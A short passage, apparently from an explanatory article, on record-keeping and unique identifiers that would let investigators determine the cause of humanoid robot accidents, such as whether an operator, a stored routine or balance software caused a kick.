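The operator can give that account only if it has kept the right records. Bu and colleagues recorded video from the robots, the surrounding plaza and the operators at work, and they recommend logging data such as the robots' speed. Similar records and a log of every command could show whether a person, a stored routine or the balance software caused a kick. Because the records would also capture many visitors who had nothing to do with an accident, a shop could delete the records after a few days unless something went wrong.

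Investigators also need to know which robot was involved. The Chinese draft plan that Xinhua describes includes unique identifiers for humanoids. If operators listed these in accident reports, investigators could tell whether injuries in different cities involved the same model, or even the same machine under a new owner.
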